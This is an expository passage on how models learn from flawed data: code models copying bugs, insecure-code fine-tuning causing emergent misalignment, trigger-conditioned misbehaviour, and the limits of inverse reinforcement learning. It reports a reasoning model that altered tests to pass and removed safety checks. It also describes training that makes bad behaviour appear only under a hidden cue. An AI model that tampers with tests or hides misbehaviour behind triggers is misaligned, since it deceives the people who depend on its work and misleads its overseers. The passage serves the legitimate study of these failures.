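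In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four smaller models passed the tests 41 to 55 percent of the time when they completed a correct half-written program, 3.9 to 9.3 percent when they started from nothing, and at most 3.1 percent when the half-written program contained a potential bug. The models often wrote the same continuation for the buggy program as for the correct one, so some of the drop probably came from failing to notice the bug rather than from imitating a careless programmer.

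*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models write known bugs or their fixes. The 16,899 bugs came from popular Java projects, and each was confined to a single statement, such as a call to the wrong one of two similar functions. The researchers gave each model the code before the faulty statement and compared its continuation with the programmer's buggy version and the later fix. In a second run, they added an automatically written comment that described the correct code.

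| Model | Wrote the bug | Wrote the fix | Wrote neither | Bugs per fix | Bugs per fix with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, larger version | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 | 1.03 |
| Codex, smaller version | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| CodeGen, largest version | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| PolyCoder, largest version | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 | 1.45 |

The test contains only statements that a programmer got wrong, and Codex wrote the bug about twice as often as the fix. Such bugs occur about once in 1,600 lines, so the result doesn't mean that most of Codex's code was wrong. The most natural continuation is often the mistaken one at these points in the code, and the model may write it for the same reason the programmer did.

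The evidence suggests that many of these are shared errors. Programmers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data, so if the data included these files, it probably included the corrected versions. Codex had apparently learned a type of mistake rather than memorised particular ones, although copies of the old code may have survived elsewhere. The bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted a median of 265 commits (saved changes to a project) before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs it avoided. Codex gave bugs and fixes about the same probability, so those probabilities could not have been used to tell them apart.

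The comments more than doubled the number of fixes Codex wrote. They may have revealed the fix, but even comments describing the buggy version lowered the larger model's ratio to about 1.6 bugs per fix. Jesse and colleagues suggest that comments lead a model toward the more reliable, well-documented code in its training data.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities in recent models

Newer models still copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The agents had to write the same missing code in both tasks of a pair, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one task and less secure in the other. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower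 when the similar code was less secure.

That gap combines the effect of a bad example with the loss of a good one, because every project contained some similar code. A second experiment separated the two effects by having agents write a new web application in a folder that was either empty or already held other applications. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points compared with an empty folder.

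The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9 percent of cases when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, so failure to recognize the vulnerabilities does not explain most of the copying. When the agents were asked to explain the code instead, their answers described it as following another part of the project in 76.5 percent of cases. Security warnings reduced the copying but did not stop it.

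Models also write vulnerable code when they have no insecure example to copy. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code that had contained the vulnerability and varying amounts of the code around it, then asked agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether it withstood an attack. Six leading models wrote working programs in 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of programs that also withstood the attack, at only 25.1 percent of tasks.

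These figures overstate the danger of ordinary code, because every task comes from code where programmers had already left a vulnerability, and for most tasks Wu and colleagues favoured the vulnerabilities that were hardest to fix. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which Python had the highest rate of files with a detectable weakness, at 12.1 percent. But *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that such studies usually lack matching code written by people, so they can't show whether the models introduce weaknesses more often than the programmers they learned from.

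### What tests correct

In its early work on Codex, OpenAI used tests to select training problems. Codex wrote 100 programs for each problem, and the researchers dropped the problem if none passed, since it was probably ambiguous or too hard. Fine-tuning on reference solutions to the remaining problems raised the share of test problems that Codex solved at the first attempt by an average of 6.5 percentage points across model sizes. Part of the gain probably came because the training problems resembled the test problems.

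Developers can also use tests to label a model's own programs. The model writes several programs for a task, and the developer tests them all and pairs programs that passed (chosen) with programs that failed (rejected). In reinforcement learning, a passing program earns a reward instead. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes several related methods, including CodeDPO, which builds pairs from a model's own programs to improve correctness and efficiency.

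The score log(p₊/p₋) from the lawyers' example shows which errors this training can remove. Suppose that 60 percent of a model's programs for some task crash when given an empty list, a mistake it learned from programmers. If one of the tests uses an empty list, no passing program has the bug, so the bug's score falls without limit, however many programmers make the mistake. If no test uses an empty list, and the bug is unrelated to the other failures, 60 percent of both the passing and the failing programs have it. Its score is then 0, so training does not make it more or less common. A trick that helps a program pass without solving the task, such as returning memorised answers, gets a positive score.

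Many security flaws go untested, because a program that mishandles a malicious file may work perfectly with ordinary ones. This could explain why far more of the programs worked than were secure, though Wu and colleagues did not examine how developers trained the models.

People also write the tests and can get them wrong. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues found many existing tests unsuitable because the tests checked a program's text instead of its behaviour. A program could sometimes pass by including a particular comment, so the experts rewrote the tests. The Codex paper cites an older system that searched for bug fixes by trial and error. Most of its proposed fixes passed weak tests by deleting the failing feature.

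Language models can also learn to cheat from a flaw in the grader, without any programmer's example. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model trained on programming tasks with a grader that failed to detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80 percent of the time, whereas the same model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. The cheating model was also more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks while pursuing another goal.

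### Commits, reviews and merges

The history of a software project also contains preference pairs. In a commit that fixes a bug, the old code is the rejected option and the new code is the chosen one, with the rest of the project and the bug report as context. When a reviewer asks for a correction, the versions before and after it form another pair. As in translators' post-edits, a flaw that nobody noticed appears in both versions, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. Programmers' corrections are easier to check than translators', because a developer can run both versions and keep only the pairs in which the old code fails a test and the new code passes.

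Clean pairs of buggy and fixed code are scarcer than bug-fix commits. Jesse and colleagues started with 63,923 single-statement fixes. They had 34,595 left after excluding fixes that came with other changes, and 16,899 after removing duplicates. If a commit fixes a bug and renames ten variables, training on it rewards the new names as well as the fix.

Merge decisions are harder to interpret. The maintainers of a shared project either merge a proposed change into it or close the proposal. Merged and closed changes usually solve different problems, though a developer could still treat the merged ones as chosen and the closed ones as rejected. Maintainers may also close a sound change because someone else fixed the bug first or because the author stopped replying.

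A merge also combines several judgements in one label. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates preferences that have a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those that don't, such as conciseness. Tests can settle some questions of correctness and security. But a maintainer who merges a clumsy, correct change and rejects an elegant, faulty one leaves no record of how she weighed correctness against elegance.

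Merge decisions also don't record how the code behaves afterwards. All the bugs that Jesse and colleagues studied had entered a project as ordinary code. They cite research in which such bugs took around 240 days to fix and the automated checks that many projects run on every change caught none of them. A developer who collects merge decisions before the fix will label the buggy code as preferred. Waiting for later fixes would improve the labels only for merged changes, because a rejected change never runs in the project. This is the selective labels problem again. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that the usual evaluations of coding agents also miss how code behaves after it is accepted.

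A merge is even weaker evidence when nobody has read the code carefully. Sun and colleagues report that developers review a shrinking share of the code agents write.

### Insecure code and harmful answers to other questions

Training a model on flawed work can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

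*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. The 6 percent figure is therefore a better guide to how common the effect was.

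Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which did not have this effect. In another control, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security course. The code was almost the same, but the harmful answers largely disappeared. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the apparent reason for writing insecure code as well as on the code itself.

Later results weaken that conclusion. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples gave harmful answers when a question included cues from its training, such as a statement that the task was educational. Nadaf trained a smaller model on each dataset and found misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the teaching version.

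The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually emerged late in training, after the model had learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the effect and preserved at least 90 percent of that skill.

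One explanation is that a language model learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of characters. Someone who secretly hands over unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so training that makes this character more likely can change the model's answers on every subject. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature of GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

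### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions for each subject, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, slightly more with subtle errors than with obvious ones.

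The researchers then mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the coding examples to produce even a mild effect. The internal feature was already more active with 5 percent bad examples, before harmful answers appeared.

Evidence on legal and financial mixtures is weaker. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, report noticeable misalignment only when more than 75 percent of the legal, financial or health examples were wrong, and none at any share of wrong code. But they contradict themselves about smaller shares, calling the effects of 10 to 25 percent wrong data insignificant in the results section and writing in the conclusion that performance and safety drop dramatically at 10 percent.

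The share of insecure code needed to produce harmful answers also depends on what the good examples are and how researchers test the model. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on 90 percent insecure code gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25.0 percent of the time when told to format its answer as a Python string. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate for Python-formatted answers was still 22.3 percent. Since the good examples were conversations and the bad ones were code, the model could learn to limit its bad behavior to requests that looked like programming.

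To repair a model trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on just 120 secure examples, which removed nearly all its harmful answers. Dubiński and colleagues instead used up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. Their models could then pass the standard questions but still give harmful answers to code-like requests.

### When good data strengthen the effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding good examples can even make the bad ones more effective. Each bad example showed an assistant gaming the criteria used to judge its work, and came with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The good examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

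After training on only the bad examples, the small model Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under the grading instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7 percent, when bad examples made up 20 percent of a training set of the same size. The model trained on this mixed set had a rate of 4.5 percent under the ordinary instruction, so a test without the grading instruction would have missed the problem.

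The bad examples need a trigger, a feature that the good ones lack. In another experiment, a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A new copy trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the new copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never answered other users in German. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names.

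Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the bad data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the unusual behaviour. The model mostly attributes it to the task, which is the larger feature. Good examples of the same task without the trigger rule out that explanation. The predicted strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

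where n_p and n_c are the numbers of bad and good examples, and q measures how closely the good tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 good examples of the same task raises L to about 0.76, but adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

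In the grading experiment, replacing the good examples with general instructions reduced the misalignment rate from 15.7 to 9.7 percent, and replacing them with school mathematics problems reduced it to 6.0 percent. Records of professional work contain many possible triggers, such as a hospital's template or an employee's signature. If one office's files were systematically dishonest, the contrast with honest files from other offices might make a model dishonest only when it sees that office's template. Clarke and colleagues did not test such records, and most of their experiments used two small language models and purpose-built data.

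### Honest mistakes

The bad examples in these experiments differed greatly from ordinary professional mistakes. Researchers or their models wrote insecure code and wrong advice on purpose, often in every example, and it would usually have harmed the person asking for help. A programmer who makes a simple bug once in 1,600 lines is trying to write correct code and will usually fix the bug if she notices it. Her mistake suggests haste or a misunderstanding, so training on it should do little to make a model imitate deliberate sabotage.

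Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real mistakes, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public projects and about 5,000 poor answers to math questions. The models that remained coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time, and the feature linked to questionable characters was not very active.

This result offers limited reassurance because training on human-written data could make GPT-4o incoherent after 5 to 10 steps. The models that remained coherent may have had too little training for emergent misalignment to appear. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that human-written data could cause it, especially if the data are more clearly malicious.

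The experiments with insecure code therefore don't show that ordinary professional records make a model malicious. The better-supported risk from those records is that the model will repeat common bugs that tests don't catch. Emergent misalignment is a more plausible concern when professionals knowingly did wrong, such as a financial adviser who recommended unsuitable products to earn commission. Her recommendations might look the same in the record as those of a colleague who misunderstood the products.

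## Whether decisions alone reveal which ones were mistakes

An honest expert's record can be as ambiguous as the financial adviser's. Suppose a doctor orders a brain scan for every patient with a headache. She may value certainty, fear lawsuits or overestimate the risk of a bleed, and her record fits all three explanations.

In an invented example, 1 percent of the patients have a bleed, so the odds are 1 to 99, and a needless scan does 1 unit of harm. The doctor scans if her estimate of the odds, multiplied by the units of harm from a missed bleed, exceeds 1.

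| Explanation | Cost of a missed bleed to the patient | Cost to the doctor | Odds she believes | Odds × total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values certainty | 200 | 0 | 1 to 99 | 2.02 |
| Fears lawsuits | 50 | 150 | 1 to 99 | 2.02 |
| Overestimates the risk | 50 | 0 | 4 to 99 | 2.02 |

If she stopped worrying about lawsuits, or learned the correct odds, the last figure would fall to 0.51 and she would not order the scan. A developer who only wants to predict her next order can ignore the difference, but a model meant to improve on her decisions should keep ordering scans in the first case and order fewer in the other two.

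Observing more patients would not show which explanation is right. If she multiplies all odds by four, her decision about every patient depends on 4 × 50, which equals 1 × 200. Under all three explanations, she would stop scanning at true odds of 1 to 200. If her orders are turned into preference pairs, "scan" is the chosen option in every pair, so training makes scanning more probable whatever her reason.

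### The impossibility argument

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a goal from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that behaviour alone can't reveal the goal of someone who makes mistakes of an unknown kind.

They treat behaviour as the result of a goal and a way of choosing. The goal is a reward function R, which assigns a score to each action in each situation. The way of choosing is a planner p, which turns a goal into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. TheTM resulting behaviour is π, so p(R) = π. They also assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

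Any goal can be combined with some planner to give the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce that behaviour. A learner that rules out no planners therefore can't rule out any goal. Whatever it then does on the person's behalf, some possible goal makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the goal. They then describe three absurd planner-goal pairs that fit the doctor's record perfectly.

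| Pair | How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Follows a fixed list of actions, whatever the goal | Nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | Always takes the action with the most points | 1 point for each action on the list, 0 for any other |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Always takes the action with the fewest points | −1 point for each action on the list, 0 for any other |

An assistant that accepted the second pair would encourage everything she does, and one that accepted the third would try to prevent it. Yet both pairs are simple. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to π, so all three are close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as program length does not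 remove the problem.

If a doctor wants healthy patients and pursues that goal imperfectly, her decisions also fit someone who wants sick patients but chooses as though she wanted healthy ones. Reversing both the goal and the way she acts on it takes very little code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

The last step, that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation must record the size of every bias, for example that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple method of separating goals from errors. The sensible explanation could still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be complicated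 and still be the shortest description of what physicists observe. But even if the conjecture is false, the absurd pairs are only slightly longer than the sensible one and the reversed pair is about as long, so the learner would be relying on tiny differences in length that depend on the programming language.

### Why preference data have the same problem

The second absurd pair resembles what preference optimisation learns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the score log π(a | s), the logarithm of how often a person takes action a in situation s, always fits the person's behaviour perfectly. The score in direct preference optimisation (DPO), β · log(π/π₀), has nearly the same form. It measures what experts tend to choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating such a score as a measure of people's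 welfare without further assumptions.

Paired comparisons can also reflect inattention as well as values. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as attention × (difference in value) + default, where the default is a pull toward an option unrelated to its value. Suppose the hospital's order form has the scan box already ticked, and doctors leave it ticked 90 percent of the time. The log-odds are log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. With full attention and no default, the scan is worth 2.2 more than no scan. With full attention and a default of 3.2, it is worth 1 less, and doctors choosing on value alone would usually untick the box. Neither more data nor a larger model can separate these explanations.

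### Assuming a model of human error

One approach is to specify in advance which errors people make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, someone prefers $110 in 31 days (worth 3.4) to $100 in 30 days (worth 3.2), but on day 30 they take the $100 (worth 100) over $110 the next day (worth 55).

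In one example, a simulated person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Neither random error nor a simple preference for doughnuts explains this route well. The learner considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting, and calculates how probable each is given the route. After three trips, two of which ended at the doughnut shop, it put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. A learner that allowed only for random error inferred a preference for doughnuts.

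When 120 people saw similar routes, they rated the explanations involving temptation highest. That supports the learner as a model of how people interpret one another, but people could share a mistaken interpretation.

The learner could detect temptation because it affected the route, but the doctor's scans don't reveal her motive. If her three possible motives start out equally probable and each predicts a scan for every patient, each still has a probability of one third after 1,000 scans. A developer who left false beliefs out of the model would get a more confident answer, but that answer would be wrong if the doctor overestimates the risk.

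Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the doctor judges the risks correctly, the risk at which she starts to treat shows how she weighs the two possible errors. A doctor who treats only when the risk is above 2 percent regards a missed heart attack as 49 times as bad as a needless treatment (0.98/0.02). If every case were obvious, doctors with different values would make the same decisions, so those decisions would not show how each doctor weighs the errors.

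The scanning doctor scans every patient, so her record shows only that her threshold is below the lowest risk among them. Even if she scanned only some patients, the method would work only if she estimated risks correctly. It would attribute her fourfold exaggeration of risk to a fourfold greater concern about missed bleeds. Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to doctors who ignore some of the facts but make the best use of the rest, but not to doctors who exaggerate every risk.

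Some errors make a person's goal easier to infer, if the learner knows about those errors. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole regardless of which of two nearby rewards is larger. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### Learning the errors from tasks with a known goal

A learner with the wrong model of human error can draw the wrong conclusions about what people want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes all errors to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the errors from data.

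One study simulated people with various biases moving through small grids, where some squares gave points and others took them away. In one version, a neural network was first trained on 7,000 examples that included the value of every square, and learned how the person turned a goal into moves. It then inferred the values in 1,000 new grids. This assumes that people plan the same way on similar tasks. Another version used no examples with known values. It started with a network trained to plan perfectly and then adjusted it, which assumes that people are nearly rational.

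The table shows how many points a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum. The middle column averages over 12 kinds of simulated people, and the last column covers only the kind that made no errors.

| How the learner treated errors | All 12 kinds | No errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed there were none | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Assumed random errors, with worse moves less likely | 79.7% | 73.9% |
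| Learned them from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Learned them, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Learned them, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning calculation, errors not learned | 71.9% | 98.1% |

In the fifth row, the learner made no assumption about rationality and recovered almost nothing, as one would expect from the impossibility argument. Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this imperfection outweighed the benefit of learning the errors. Their table supports this for people who behaved consistently, but for some who also made random errors, the exact calculation earned as little as 8.7 percent.

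A contest that rewards accurate estimates of risk could give the doctor a task with a known goal. If she estimates a 4 percent risk for patients similar to a group in which 1 percent had a bleed, her record fits a cost of 50 better than one of 200. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example from tennis, where researchers can infer a server's beliefs because the server clearly wants to win. Chess programs can identify blunders because the goal of chess is also known. But the doctor's estimates in the contest are informative only if she judges risk the same way on the ward, where she is tired and a mistake could end her career.

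Doctors also change how they make decisions. If a doctor began to scan every patient after missing a bleed, the miss may have altered her beliefs, her values or both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume that the way people choose stays fixed.

### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters which inaccuracies a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses the standard assumption that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β is higher for more consistent people.

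Assuming the wrong β changes the scale of the inferred values but not which action is better. If a doctor scans 90 percent of the time, the inferred difference in value between scanning and not scanning is 2.2 when β is 1 and 1.1 when β is 2, so scanning is better in both cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a wrong assumption about an expert's randomness as a change of scale. A learner that only needs to know the best action can tolerate even more error in its assumptions about the expert. Skalse and Abate prove that such a learner finds the best action if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This condition holds when mistakes are scattered, as they were in chess, but not when experts share the same mistake.

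A wrong assumption about the expert's beliefs can make the learner infer the wrong values. If the learner assumes that the doctor knows the risk is 1 percent when she thinks it is 4 percent, it infers a cost of 200 instead of 50. A model that used this cost with accurate risks would still scan everyone. Her false belief would have become part of the model's values, so correcting its medical knowledge would not remove the error.

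Assuming the wrong discount rate can also lead a learner to infer a harmful goal. Suppose a doctor admits patients according to need and values a point tomorrow at 0.95 of a point today. A learner that assumes 0.96 can explain her decisions equally well after adding two items to her goal, a gain of 960 points for each admission and a loss of 1,000 the next day, because 960 − 0.96 × 1,000 = 0. At her real rate, the two items add 960 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 10 points to every admission, so a model that pursued the inferred goal at that rate would admit people who don't need a bed.

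In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly correct assumptions do not guarantee a nearly correct inferred goal. They had expected otherwise in 2022. However small the error in the discount rate or in the model of how the world responds to actions, the inferred goal can be almost unrelated to the true one. Small errors in measuring behaviour can have the same effect. A doctor who orders scans 50.1 percent of the time seems to favour them slightly, and one who orders them 49.9 percent of the time seems to oppose them, but 1,000 decisions are too few to distinguish the two rates.

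These are worst-case results, and they allow for very odd goals, such as those with the extra 960 and 1,000 points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such goals in advance might avoid some of the problem. That would help less with the scanning doctor than with the admissions example, because 50 and 200 are both plausible penalties for a missed bleed.

### Evidence from outside the record

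The doctor's three motives predict different behaviour in situations that her record does not contain.

| Test | Values certainty | Fears lawsuits | Overestimates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her for the risk | About 1% | About 1% | About 4% |
| Move her to a hospital where nobody sues | Still scans | Stops | Still scans |
| Convince her that the risk is 1% | Still scans | Still scans | Stops |

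Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations. Watching her play when she already knows his hand would help to distinguish them, but interpreting that behaviour would still require assumptions, such as that she wants the same thing in both games.

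*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) examines when controlling the outcomes an expert sees can expose her bias. Suppose a treatment succeeds in half of all patients, and a doctor recognises every success but mistakes 40 percent of failures for successes. The treatment seems to her to work 70 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). She will choose exactly as an accurate doctor would if it really worked that often, so an observer who sees only her choices can't detect the bias. If she instead discounts failures because she already believes in the treatment, a long series of arranged failures exposes the bias, because an accurate doctor would stop using the treatment and she would not. The same test can miss a bias that does not depend on her beliefs. A hospital could run such a test only on simulated patients.

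An expert's later corrections are imperfect evidence of mistakes. If a doctor orders a scan for a patient's headache and cancels it the next morning, she may have noticed a mistake, or the headache may have gone away. A correction is most informative when she has learned nothing new about the patient in between.

Stated reasons can distinguish motives that lead to the same decision, but a doctor who fears lawsuits is unlikely to say so in a note that a lawyer may read. She may also misjudge her own motives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and described their values differently when the questions came in a different order.

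A second expert helps most by estimating the risk, rather than just saying whether they would have ordered the scan. If a colleague would not have ordered it, the two doctors may disagree about the risk or about how bad a missed bleed is. If the colleague estimates the risk from the same file without seeing the order, a difference in their estimates suggests that they disagree about the scan because they disagree about the risk. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence, because both doctors may have learned the same exaggerated figure in medical school.

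### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Outcomes can provide a more objective measure of risk. If the doctor scans 1,000 patients and finds 10 bleeds, the risk is 1 percent. Whether the other 990 scans were a mistake still depends on how bad it is to miss a bleed. If missing one is as bad as doing 200 scans, finding the 10 bleeds is worth 2,000 scans and justifies the 1,000 performed, but if it is only as bad as 50 scans, finding them is worth just 500. In the study of heart attack testing, researchers could identify errors partly because they assumed that doctors want to prevent heart attacks and deaths.

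Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that outcomes are a flawed measure of individual decisions, since "a good outcome is not the same as a good decision". Judging decisions by their outcomes marks some good ones as errors, such as sensible heart tests that find nothing, and hides bad ones. If a missed bleed is assigned a loss of 50, a careless doctor who sends home patients with a 10 percent risk of a bleed is wrong every time, but the outcome will make the decision look right nine times out of ten.

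Helzner also objects that judging decisions by their outcomes ignores what the decision-maker knew and wanted at the time. Asking experts to label the correct choices instead is expensive, and the labels depend on which experts one asks. Helzner proposes measuring how consistently someone's choices follow their own beliefs and values. In simulations, this method measured consistency well but could barely separate beliefs from values. Adding choices between gambles with stated probabilities narrowed the uncertainty about values by less than 1 percent, even though the person's own beliefs about risk play no part in such choices.

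The scanning doctor could get an excellent score on a test of consistency by faithfully following her exaggerated estimates. The hospital could detect her error by checking her estimates, rather than her decisions, against patient outcomes. Over many patients luck averages out, and a doctor who says 4 percent when 1 percent have a bleed is wrong about the risk, whatever she values. The hospital would still need patients or a clinical guideline to decide how much worse a missed bleed is than a needless scan.
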